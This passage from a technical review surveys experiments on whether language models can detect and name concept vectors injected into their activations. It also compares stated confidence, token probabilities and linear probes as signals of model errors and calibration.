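Most control questions are about familiar facts, whereas the detection question involves a strange claim about the model itself. An injection could make a model more willing to accept strange claims without affecting its answers about geography. Lederman and Mahowald tested this on Qwen3-235B by keeping the form of the detection prompt and changing its subject. In one prompt, the model was told that on half of the trials the researcher would give it the sensation of having hands, and was asked whether it had hands it could feel. In another, it was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

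With a strong injection at layer 30, the model said it had hands on 29% of trials and said "yes" to the question about the cow on 16.3%. In the same setting, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers. But when Lederman and Mahowald showed it a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection, it said "yes" at many layers about as often as it did about itself. It had no evidence about the other model, so at those layers its reports about itself aren't good evidence that it detected the injection. Lederman and Mahowald restrict their later experiments to settings where the model reported injections in itself much more often than in another model.

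They also asked 20 ordinary questions without this form. Qwen normally said "no" to 18 of them, and with an injection it said "yes" to 17 of those less than 3% of the time. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%, and this model often guesses "apple" when asked to name an injected concept. A general push toward "yes" would have affected more of these questions.

Without an injection, Qwen incorrectly answered "yes" to the other two questions. With an injection, it answered "yes" only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. A pull toward uncertainty could explain these drops, but each question was asked only once without an injection, so the original "yes" may not have been a confident answer. The logit lens results from the middle layers are stronger evidence against the pull, because in those layers injection moved the answers to ordinary questions whose answer was "no"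 even further toward "no".

Even an effect that appears only on the detection question could be a side effect, if the model says "yes" only to get a chance to talk about the concept. Readers raise this possibility in a discussion of Morris and Plunkett's *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (2025). Answering "yes" to "Is the Earth flat?" gives the model no such chance, so a control question of that kind would miss the effect. Lindsey's test found little sign of it in Claude, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' prompt asks for a description of the thought only after a "yes", and they didn't try the alternative.

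### Altered activations and altered text

Even if the shift isn't just a general disturbance of the output, the model may be responding to something broader than an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that responds only to unusual states would get every answer right.

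To separate the two, they added trials in which they changed only the prompt. Before the usual description of the experiment, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that nothing else mattered, and that it had to mention the concept in every reply. They used 32 concepts and chose the layer and strength at which each model best detected real injections.

When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reported many of the real injections and rarely reported one on sham trials, as Claude had. But they also reported injections on many trials where only the text had changed. Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5% of those trials, but on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and none of the sham trials.

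Singh and colleagues then told the models that a third of the trials would involve an injection, a third a manipulated prompt, and a third neither. These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one version of that question:

| What the researchers changed | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| The activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
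| The text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model could detect that something had happened when the researchers altered its activations, but it was about equally likely to attribute this to the text. There is slight evidence that it could distinguish the two, since "injection" made up 52% of the replies reporting some kind of interference when the researchers had altered the activations and 38% when they had altered the text. But results varied a lot between concepts, and the other models did no better overall.

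Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-answer version can't establish that a model monitors its own activations. They don't conclude that models lack this ability, and they note that a real monitor could detect an unusual state without identifying its source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly object that text also changes a model's activations, so a model that confuses text with a direct change to its activations may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause. The two-answer version also offers no correct way to report that the prompt is meant to make the model think about sushi, which makes the test somewhat unfair. Singh and colleagues counted sampled answers, so a difference in P(yes) too small to change the answer could still distinguish the two conditions.

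Their results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model specifically recognizes an injection. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If injections usually make activations larger, the rule would be accurate, but only because it responds to size. They suggest testing such explanations with unusually large activations that nobody has altered, and with alterations that leave the size unchanged. The same tests would work for a drop in confidence. If Qwen2.5-7B became less confident whenever its activations were large, but stayed confident when an alteration left their size unchanged, its confidence would reflect the size of the activations rather than whether someone had altered them.

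## Whether the signal says what changed or only that something did

A general disturbance can make "yes" more likely whichever vector researchers inject. But a model can only choose "love" after an injection of "love" and "truth" after an injection of "truth" if information about the injected concept reaches its answer, and a general disturbance doesn't provide that information. Researchers have therefore asked models which concept they injected, where they injected it, and how strongly.

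### Measuring information about a concept

Mutual information, which measured how much information a yes-or-no answer gives about the internal condition, can also be used for guesses about which concept was injected. Suppose a researcher injects "cat" or "bread", each half the time. If the model always guesses right, each guess provides 1 bit. If it always guesses "cat", it is right half the time, but each guess provides 0 bits because it doesn't depend on the injection. If it is right 80% of the time for each concept, each guess provides 0.28 bits.

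A model that always mistakes each of the two concepts for the other also provides 1 bit, although it is never right. Mutual information measures how strongly the guess depends on the concept, so accuracy needs a separate check.

With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A model that could only distinguish a group of four concepts from the other five would provide 0.99 bits.

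### Nine concepts in a numbered list

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector for one of their nine concepts into the opening exchange, removed it, and asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B which concept, if any, they had injected. The model had to answer with a number from a list of the nine concepts and "no injection", so a tendency to write words related to the concept wouldn't help it. The researchers repeated each trial with five different orders of the list and averaged the results, so a preference for a particular number wouldn't help either.

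They used the logit lens to read the probability of each digit at layer 62 of 64, the most informative layer for most prompts. They then calculated the mutual information between the guess and the injected concept.

The accurate description of the injection, with no document, gave 0.61 bits. Adding the document on introspection raised this to 1.05 bits. The best of the 24 prompts combined the poetic question with the history of human introspection and gave 1.66 bits. All 24 gave at least 0.52 bits.

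These figures measure information inside the network, before the drop in the last two layers, so the model's answers may contain much less. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also removed the "no injection" option before the calculation and rescaled the other nine probabilities to total 100%. If the model gave 99% to "no injection", the score would depend entirely on how it divided the remaining 1%.

The results also vary a lot between concepts. This table is for the accurate description with the document on introspection.

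| Injected concept | Probability of the right concept | Average probability of that concept over all injections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

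The right concept gets 29.7% on average, compared with 11.1% for guessing, but "programming" and "truth" account for most of that. The model tends to choose these two whichever concept is injected, and the other seven average only 10.2%. Still, injecting "love" makes the model far more likely to choose it, which is good evidence of concept-specific information. With the best prompt, the model also identified "death" 89% of the time.

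The model never identified "cats" or "bread" with either prompt. Vogel's original example used the concept "cat", and the injection raised P(yes). For that concept, the model's probabilities show that something changed but almost nothing about what it was.

### Detection without identification

If detection and identification depend on the same process, prompts that improve one should improve the other. Across the 24 prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between mutual information and sensitivity to injection. Prompts that share a description or document aren't independent, so the permutation test shuffled whole descriptions and documents, which gave p = 0.007.

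Sensitivity here means P(yes) on injected trials, which also rises if a prompt makes the model say "yes" to everything. The model was most informative about the concept under a prompt where its detection accuracy was at chance, so the correlation is weaker evidence for a shared process than it appears.

The two larger models showed no significant correlation (0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-72B). Qwen2.5-72B detected injections better than the 32B model, but its mutual information never exceeded 1.19 bits, and Llama-3.3-70B's never exceeded 0.92 bits.

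### Asking about the wrong concept

Sridharan tested for concept-specific information with yes-or-no questions. Each question named a concept, and Sridharan injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that recognized the injected concept should have moved further toward "yes" when it matched the one in the question.

The test paired each of 50 concepts with the five whose vectors were least similar to its own. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference, as we would expect if the models responded to any injection in the same way.

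But the test may have missed a narrow effect. It combined seven depths and five strengths, and in other experiments, models could name concepts only at some of these settings. Answering a yes-or-no question may also be harder than choosing from a list. A faint trace of "love" only has to make one option on a list more likely than the others, whereas here the network has to compare the trace with the question and turn a match into "yes".

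### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that a concept vector was injected, but not which concept it represents. When a model names the right concept, they say, it does so only because the vector makes it more likely to talk about that concept. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and asked for a written answer. Qwen detected the injection 53.9% of the time at the best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer.

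Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word". Both models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, and this was still true of Qwen after Lederman and Mahowald excluded "apple". If the models had partial information about the concept, we would expect guesses related to it, such as "lake" for "ocean".

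A default answer can hide information, though, just as a constant "no" can. Lederman and Mahowald graded the words the model wrote, so their analysis of wrong guesses can't show whether injecting "ocean" made "ocean" more likely on a trial where the model said "apple".

A second experiment replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." This never caused a false report when nothing was injected. With an injection, it improved identification more than detection at every layer. Qwen's detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points, and its rate of correct names by at most 17.7. So a clue in the text can help a model name a concept more than it helps the model notice the injection. The experiment doesn't show where a correct name comes from when there is no such clue.

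In Lederman and Mahowald's third experiment, stopping the injection before the reply made Qwen mention the right concept less often only when the injection was at layer 50 or above. Stopping it made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where they consider detection most credible. For injections at these layers, whatever helps Qwen name the concept seems to be in place before it starts to reply.

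The fourth experiment measured when guesses about the concept appeared. Qwen often said in its first word whether it had detected an injection. Wrong guesses about the concept came about 12 words into the reply. Right guesses came after about 15 words when the vector was injected at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was injected at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the vector needs time to push the model away from its default guess. The same delay would also appear if the model needed several words to identify a faint concept.

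### The same injection with a different question

If the vector only makes a model talk about the concept, the model should mention the concept whatever it is asked. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this in models that process both images and text. They showed each model a plain gray image and asked what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was, injecting a concept while the model wrote its reply.

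In 150 trials with an injected concept, Gemma-3-27B named the exact concept 31.3% of the time. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When asked instead for the main object and the first word that came to mind, Gemma produced the concept only 3.3% of the time under the same injection. The vector's direct push toward words about the concept therefore explains little of Gemma's success. In trials where Gemma reported an injection, it named the right concept about 70% of the time, far more often than Qwen3-235B did.

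Another of the six models, Qwen3-VL-8B, fits Lederman and Mahowald's description much better. It reported 61.3% of concept injections and 9.3% of random vectors, but named only 3.3% of the concepts. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it produced the concept 8.7% of the time. Among the five models that followed those instructions, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about thoughts, so we shouldn't expect the same answer for all models.

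Even Gemma often named a concept but was wrong about where it came from. In 22.7% of trials, it said that it saw the injected concept in the blank image, and doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. With a reworded prompt, it also reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures when nothing had been injected. For a picture of an apple, it said the injected thought was "temptation".

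### Where the change was and how strong

A model might also detect something about an injection other than its concept. Hahami and colleagues had found that a general push explained Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers. They then gave the same model two tasks that it couldn't solve through such a push.

In the first test, they showed the model ten sentences and injected a vector into one of them. They started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then compared the logits for the numbers 1 to 10. They injected the vector into each sentence in turn without changing the text, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the wording. At the best setting, layer 2 with a moderate strength, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With ten equally likely sentences, this accuracy implies at least 2.4 bits of information about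 the location, out of a possible 3.3.

In the second task, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Hahami and colleagues then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for one sentence or number would cancel out. Accuracy reached 83% at layer 3, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger differences in strength were easier to detect.

The model could locate an injection only if it came by about layer 8, and compare strengths only if it came by about layer 10. Hahami and colleagues traced the signal and found a possible reason. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, every attention head at layer 3 shifted its attention most toward the altered sentence. But the logit lens showed the right answer only 28% of the time at layer 4, rising to 72% by layer 20. The network seems to need many layers to turn the signal into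 an answer, and the disturbance fades along the way.

These results don't contradict Lederman and Mahowald, because a model can find an unusual sentence without being able to identify the concept that makes it unusual. The tasks also lacked an unrelated question with numbered answers. If an altered sentence attracts attention, the model might choose it in answer to almost any "Which sentence...?" question, including one about which sentence mentions an animal.

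Zou and colleagues ruled out the related explanation that a concept merely standing out in the text could produce the result of their own location task. When they replaced the marked words with the names of the concepts and injected nothing, the models rarely picked the replaced word.

### A trace that nobody recognizes

Lederman and Mahowald object that the numbered-list test shows only that the effects of an injection last. If "love" is still active in the stored results when the model reads the list, later layers could match it to the word "love" and favour the number beside it. The model would then give the right answer without recognizing that anyone had altered its activations.

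Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a signal that something changed, with no information about what, could combine with a surviving trace of the concept to produce both of their results. They claim that the model's responses carry information about whether they injected a concept and which one.

Lederman and Mahowald also concede that the stored results preserve information about the concept, and at some layers they found detection that their controls couldn't explain.

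Macar and colleagues argue in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that naming an injected concept is less interesting than detecting the injection. A model can unsurprisingly say "bread" after someone adds a "bread" vector in a late layer, but to detect the injection it must judge whether its state fits the context. Morris and Plunkett warn in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* that an intervention can cause an accurate report without depending on the internal state the report is supposed to describe. They consider detection the best existing safeguard against this, since a "bread" vector has no obvious link to the statement that someone injected a thought.

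Experiments on Gemma3-27B support the distinction between detecting an injected concept and naming it. Macar and colleagues supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates that keep the answer at "no" sharply reduced detection but lowered this rate only to 46.2%. Detection also worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved toward the end of the network. The two processes overlap somewhat, but the model keeps most of its ability to name a concept when detection drops sharply.

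Correct naming is therefore strong evidence against a general disturbance but weak evidence that the model recognizes an alteration. To separate recognition from a surviving trace of the injected concept, researchers could repeat the numbered-list test without mentioning injection and ask the model to pick any item. If the injected concept affected its choice just as strongly, the trace alone would explain the result.

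## Which kind of confidence carries the information

Vogel found that an injection changed a token probability, and Ferrara found that an alteration changed Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence. Neither reported the other kind of confidence for the same trials, so their results don't show which one an observer should read. Other researchers have recorded two or more kinds together, mostly on ordinary knowledge questions and without altering the network. The internal condition in these studies was whether the model knew a word, had the right answer or was working from a wrong number. In several of them, the stated confidence hardly changed while the token probability did. But in one the stated confidence indicated the condition very well, and in another only the activations showed anything.

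### One question in two forms

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to name the word that fits each of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions. A word counted as a failure if it appeared in none of 21 attempts. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words were failures.

With help, the models could often identify words they had failed to name. For a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options, whatever their order, and when told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer in all 20 samples. Across all the English failures, supplying the first letter raised the share of words that a model produced from 11.2% to 61.6%.

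Before the model tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked whether it could pick the word out of four options. In one version the model gave a rating from 0 to 100, and in the other it answered yes or no and they measured the probability of "yes", P(yes). They checked how well each number separated the words the model could name from those it couldn't. For P(yes), the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 over eight combinations of model and language. For the rating it ranged from 0.50 to 0.59, even when the prompt told the model to use the full scale and avoid round numbers. The models still used only 3 to 19 different values.

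P(yes) has a real but small advantage over the rating. The comparison slightly disadvantages the rating, because the question was about recognizing a word and the test was about naming it. Among the English words that the models failed to name and that gave a clear result, they recognized about 11 for every one they didn't. An accurate rating would therefore be high for nearly every word, whether or not the model could name it. In a fairer test, the rating didn't separate the words that a model recognized but couldn't name from those it could neither recognize nor name (0.48 to 0.56). P(yes) wasn't much better, since it was above chance in only three of the eight combinations.

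The models could also reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. They gave this reply about equally often for words they could recognize and words they couldn't. The number of such replies depended mainly on the model. For the same English definitions, Gemma-3-27B gave 4 and Mistral-7B gave 1,468.

Two other measures predicted failures better than P(yes): agreement among 20 sampled answers (AUROC 0.73 to 0.81) and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct when asked about it afterwards (0.72 to 0.84). A linear probe on the activations reached 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failures better than any of these measures, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. All of these results could arise without self-knowledge, because some definitions are hard for every model, and a signal that responds to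 hard definitions will predict failure even if it contains nothing specific to the model that produced it.

### Spoiled photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters that read both images and text. For each of 100 food photographs, the models had to choose the food's name from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test after compressing, blurring, tilting, shrinking, overexposing or darkening the photographs, each at three strengths. The models stated their confidence in every answer, and Ferdous also averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

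Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, but its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The error counts are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Photographs | Errors in about 100 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
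|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest shrinking | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The difference on clean photographs depends on a single error, though Ferdous describes it as statistically robust because the two confidence intervals don't overlap. With one error, the AUROC is the share of right answers that scored higher than that error, and a random score would reach an AUROC of 0.92 about 8% of the time. Resampling the data can't fix this, since every resample contains the same error or none. The rows with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence and show a difference in the same direction, though they come from the same 100 photographs, and the same hard ones may cause errors in several rows.

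Most of the errors in the table come from the darkest photographs, where the token probability did no better than the stated number. The token probability fell by only 0.057 on average while accuracy fell by 77 percentage points. So it was useful for finding occasional mistakes on legible photographs but failed on almost illegible ones.

The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence. In a short trial with the best of three prompts, one of five replies contained a usable number. SmolVLM's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, depending on the condition.

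Ferdous concludes that these models know more about their own errors than they state. A simpler explanation also fits. When two names suit a photograph about equally well, the model divides its probability between them, which lowers the probability of whichever one it gives. The probability is therefore informative even if the model makes no separate judgement about its answer.

### A wrong number that only the activations reveal

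Neither kind of confidence was much use in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), which tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step arithmetic problems. The prompt included an earlier step, presented as the model's own reply, and in some trials that step contained a mistake, such as a result ten times too large. Linear probes separated these trials from those with a correct step almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. They also worked on kinds of mistake missing from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 each time.

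Goel and colleagues computed six measures from the token probabilities of the model's next reply. The best one detected mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. This isn't surprising, because the next step of a calculation follows as clearly from a wrong number as from a right one. For Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, one measure of uncertainty was lower after a mistake than without one (an AUROC of 0.308). When the models had to state their confidence, they almost always chose one end of the scale or the other, and their error rates were about the same at both ends. When they didn't have to, the models that answered without written reasoning never expressed doubt.

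The probes could not predict whether the mistake would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample was small. The published accuracies are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 31% of them even when the earlier step was correct. So at most about 27 problems per model could have gone from right to wrong. If each problem counts once, the standard error is about 0.07 or more, and the true AUROC could still be 0.6.

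The mistake was also in the text, where a careful reader could have found it. So the probes show that the network registered something about what it had read, which is different from detecting a change to its own activations. But someone watching the output faces the same problem as with Ferrara's yes-or-no answers, because the reply left out information that was in the network.

### A test in which stated confidence worked

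*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with two larger commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence in the same reply. After the researchers removed one disputed question, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

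DeepSeek made only 9 errors and Claude 8, so these figures are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 0.05 and 0.06, but they are far above chance. The marking may have raised them a little. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic marking rejected and found that several were right, but they did not check the answers it accepted, so any wrong ones still count as right.

Meyer and colleagues did not record token probabilities, so we don't know whether these would have done better than stated confidence. In a second step, they asked each model how likely its answer was to be true, and this number did slightly worse for DeepSeek (0.920) and slightly better for Claude (0.959). Agreement with three further sampled answers did clearly worse than stated confidence for both models (0.765 and 0.790). Rewording the request changed the confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and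 moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Small models are much less stable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. If the formats measured the same thing, their results should have risen and fallen together, but the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

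The ratings were also very high, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or more. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and passing earned nothing, so answering has a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that was really 90% sure would never pass, but the Qwen models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a rating of at least 90.

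The difference between the two studies could come from the size or age of the models, or from the questions. Ferrara's result doesn't fit a simple rule about size, because Qwen2.5-7B is one of the models whose stated confidence did badly here.

### How a model produces the number

A model might work out its stated confidence when asked, by going back over the question and its answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and look it up later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions.

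The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a colon, after which the model gave its rating. In a language model, the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at the line break therefore can't depend on the later request for a rating, so if they contain the confidence, the network computed it before the request.

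Kumaran and colleagues made a vector from the difference between high- and low-confidence trials. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence rating and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. The same change at the final colon had its largest effect at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

They then copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying between two trials with the same confidence had a much smaller effect, so the disruption from copying alone doesn't explain the drop.

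In a further test, they stopped the final colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while cutting it off from the question and the answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Cutting off the line break had this effect with a very short prompt but made no difference with the original one, probably because the information could still reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between.

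These experiments are good evidence that Gemma mostly retrieves an assessment it has already made. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B may have produced its confidence in "no change" the same way, but nobody has traced the process in that setting.

The stored assessment is also largely separate from the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10.0%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer in a richer way than simply reading those probabilities. Some of the gap may only reflect that the activations consist of thousands of numbers and the comparison used six. Stated confidence was also no better than the average log probability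 of the answer at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Being right and standing by an answer

Part of that extra content may concern what the model will do next. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted abstention only to the extent that they tracked correctness. The activations after the answer already contained the later decision, before the prompt mentioned the option to abstain. In these activations, the direction for the decision was nearly at right angles to the direction for correctness.

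In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 trivia questions with four options each. Stated confidence and token probability had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. In Gemma, adding or subtracting a confidence vector moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, so this kind of confidence influences what the model does.

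They also found that activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. This is hard to reconcile with the line-break experiments, in which changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. Differences between the tasks may explain the discrepancy. When the prompt lists four options, the model has already read its eventual answer before it chooses, so it can assess that answer earlier.

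If stated confidence mostly reflects commitment, the drop in Ferrara's experiment means that the altered model was less committed to its answer of "no change". This could be because the model detected the alteration, or equally because of the general loss of certainty that Sridharan describes.

### Good calibration with little information

A stated confidence that rarely varies can still look good by the most common measure. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with the Brier score, which has three parts:

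Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the same gap squared, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. The models were right on 28.15% of the 842 questions with all three signals, which gives an uncertainty of 0.202.

| Signal | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
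|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but is the least useful of the three. Always answering 28% would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence lowers that score by 0.031, and agreement among samples lowers it by 0.056. The stated values here come from the five labels, after calibration. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, they never rose above 50%.

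Anyone who can see only a model's text can get a rough estimate of its answer probabilities by sampling. Sampling did better than stated confidence here, which fits the results of Xia and colleagues and Ferdous, but Meyer and colleagues found the opposite. They took three extra samples instead of ten, which makes agreement between samples a cruder measure, and their models' stated confidence was far better to begin with.

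The probe's result also needs some caution because, as in the word-naming experiment, some of what looks like information about the model is actually about the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether a model's sampled answers would agree. For factual recall questions, a classifier that only counted the words in the question usually predicted this as well as a probe on the early layers did.

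### Older findings about calibration

Researchers have read a model's assessment of its own answers from token probabilities since 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). According to the summary in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), they found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks with a single question and answer.

Tran shows that this doesn't carry over neatly to conversations. Users in Tran's study asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, agreed with it, corrected it or suggested a wrong answer. Four measures moved in different directions over the same exchanges. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved. The probability of the answer's tokens often rose. P(True) barely changed unless the user suggested a wrong answer, and it dropped by 0.85 on average when the model switched from a right answer to the wrong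 one.

The fourth measure was the score from a linear probe that Tran had trained to recognize right answers in the first exchange. The score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. It rose on 79 of 80 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice. The probe seems to have responded to whether the model kept its answer. This pattern did not appear on new questions for most of the other models Tran tested, so it may not hold for probes in general.

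Researchers also warned early on that post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, harms the calibration of token probabilities. Ferdous cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that, after training on human feedback, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Ferdous also notes that researchers working on image models then adopted stated confidence as their usual measure.

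Later results suggest that poorly calibrated probabilities can still contain most of the information. In Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study, GPT-4o's probabilities were far too extreme, and correcting them required dividing its logits by 4.1. With two options, this turns a probability of 98% into about 72%. After the correction, the calibration error was 0.046, and the probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. With only two options, dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so this kind of correction improves calibration without affecting discrimination. Gemma 3 27B's probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.62 in the same study, and rescaling would do little to improve it.

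None of this shows how much of the problem post-training causes. Measuring that requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. Ghosh and colleagues planned to do this for the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, but had to abandon the comparison because the base version almost always used just two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

A correction can also fail when conditions change. Ferdous fitted one to clean photographs. It reduced the calibration error in most other conditions but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in the darkest photographs.

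### What confidence training teaches

Training can also improve a model's confidence estimates. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the tests used topics missing from the training data.

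Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but Yax and colleagues took this second measurement by reading confidence from a linear probe on the last layer instead of asking the models to state a number. So we can't attribute all of the improvement to training.

They then looked at what the trained confidence was responding to. One candidate is accuracy, the probability of the right option. The other is consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

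consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities over them, in natural logarithms. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence that follows accuracy should be close to zero, and one that follows consistency should be high.

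On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although the model scored lower than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

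Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. Their arithmetic topics differed mainly in difficulty, and the test topic fell between topics the model had trained on. The medical topics were much further apart. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the distance from the training data grew (a correlation of 0.49).

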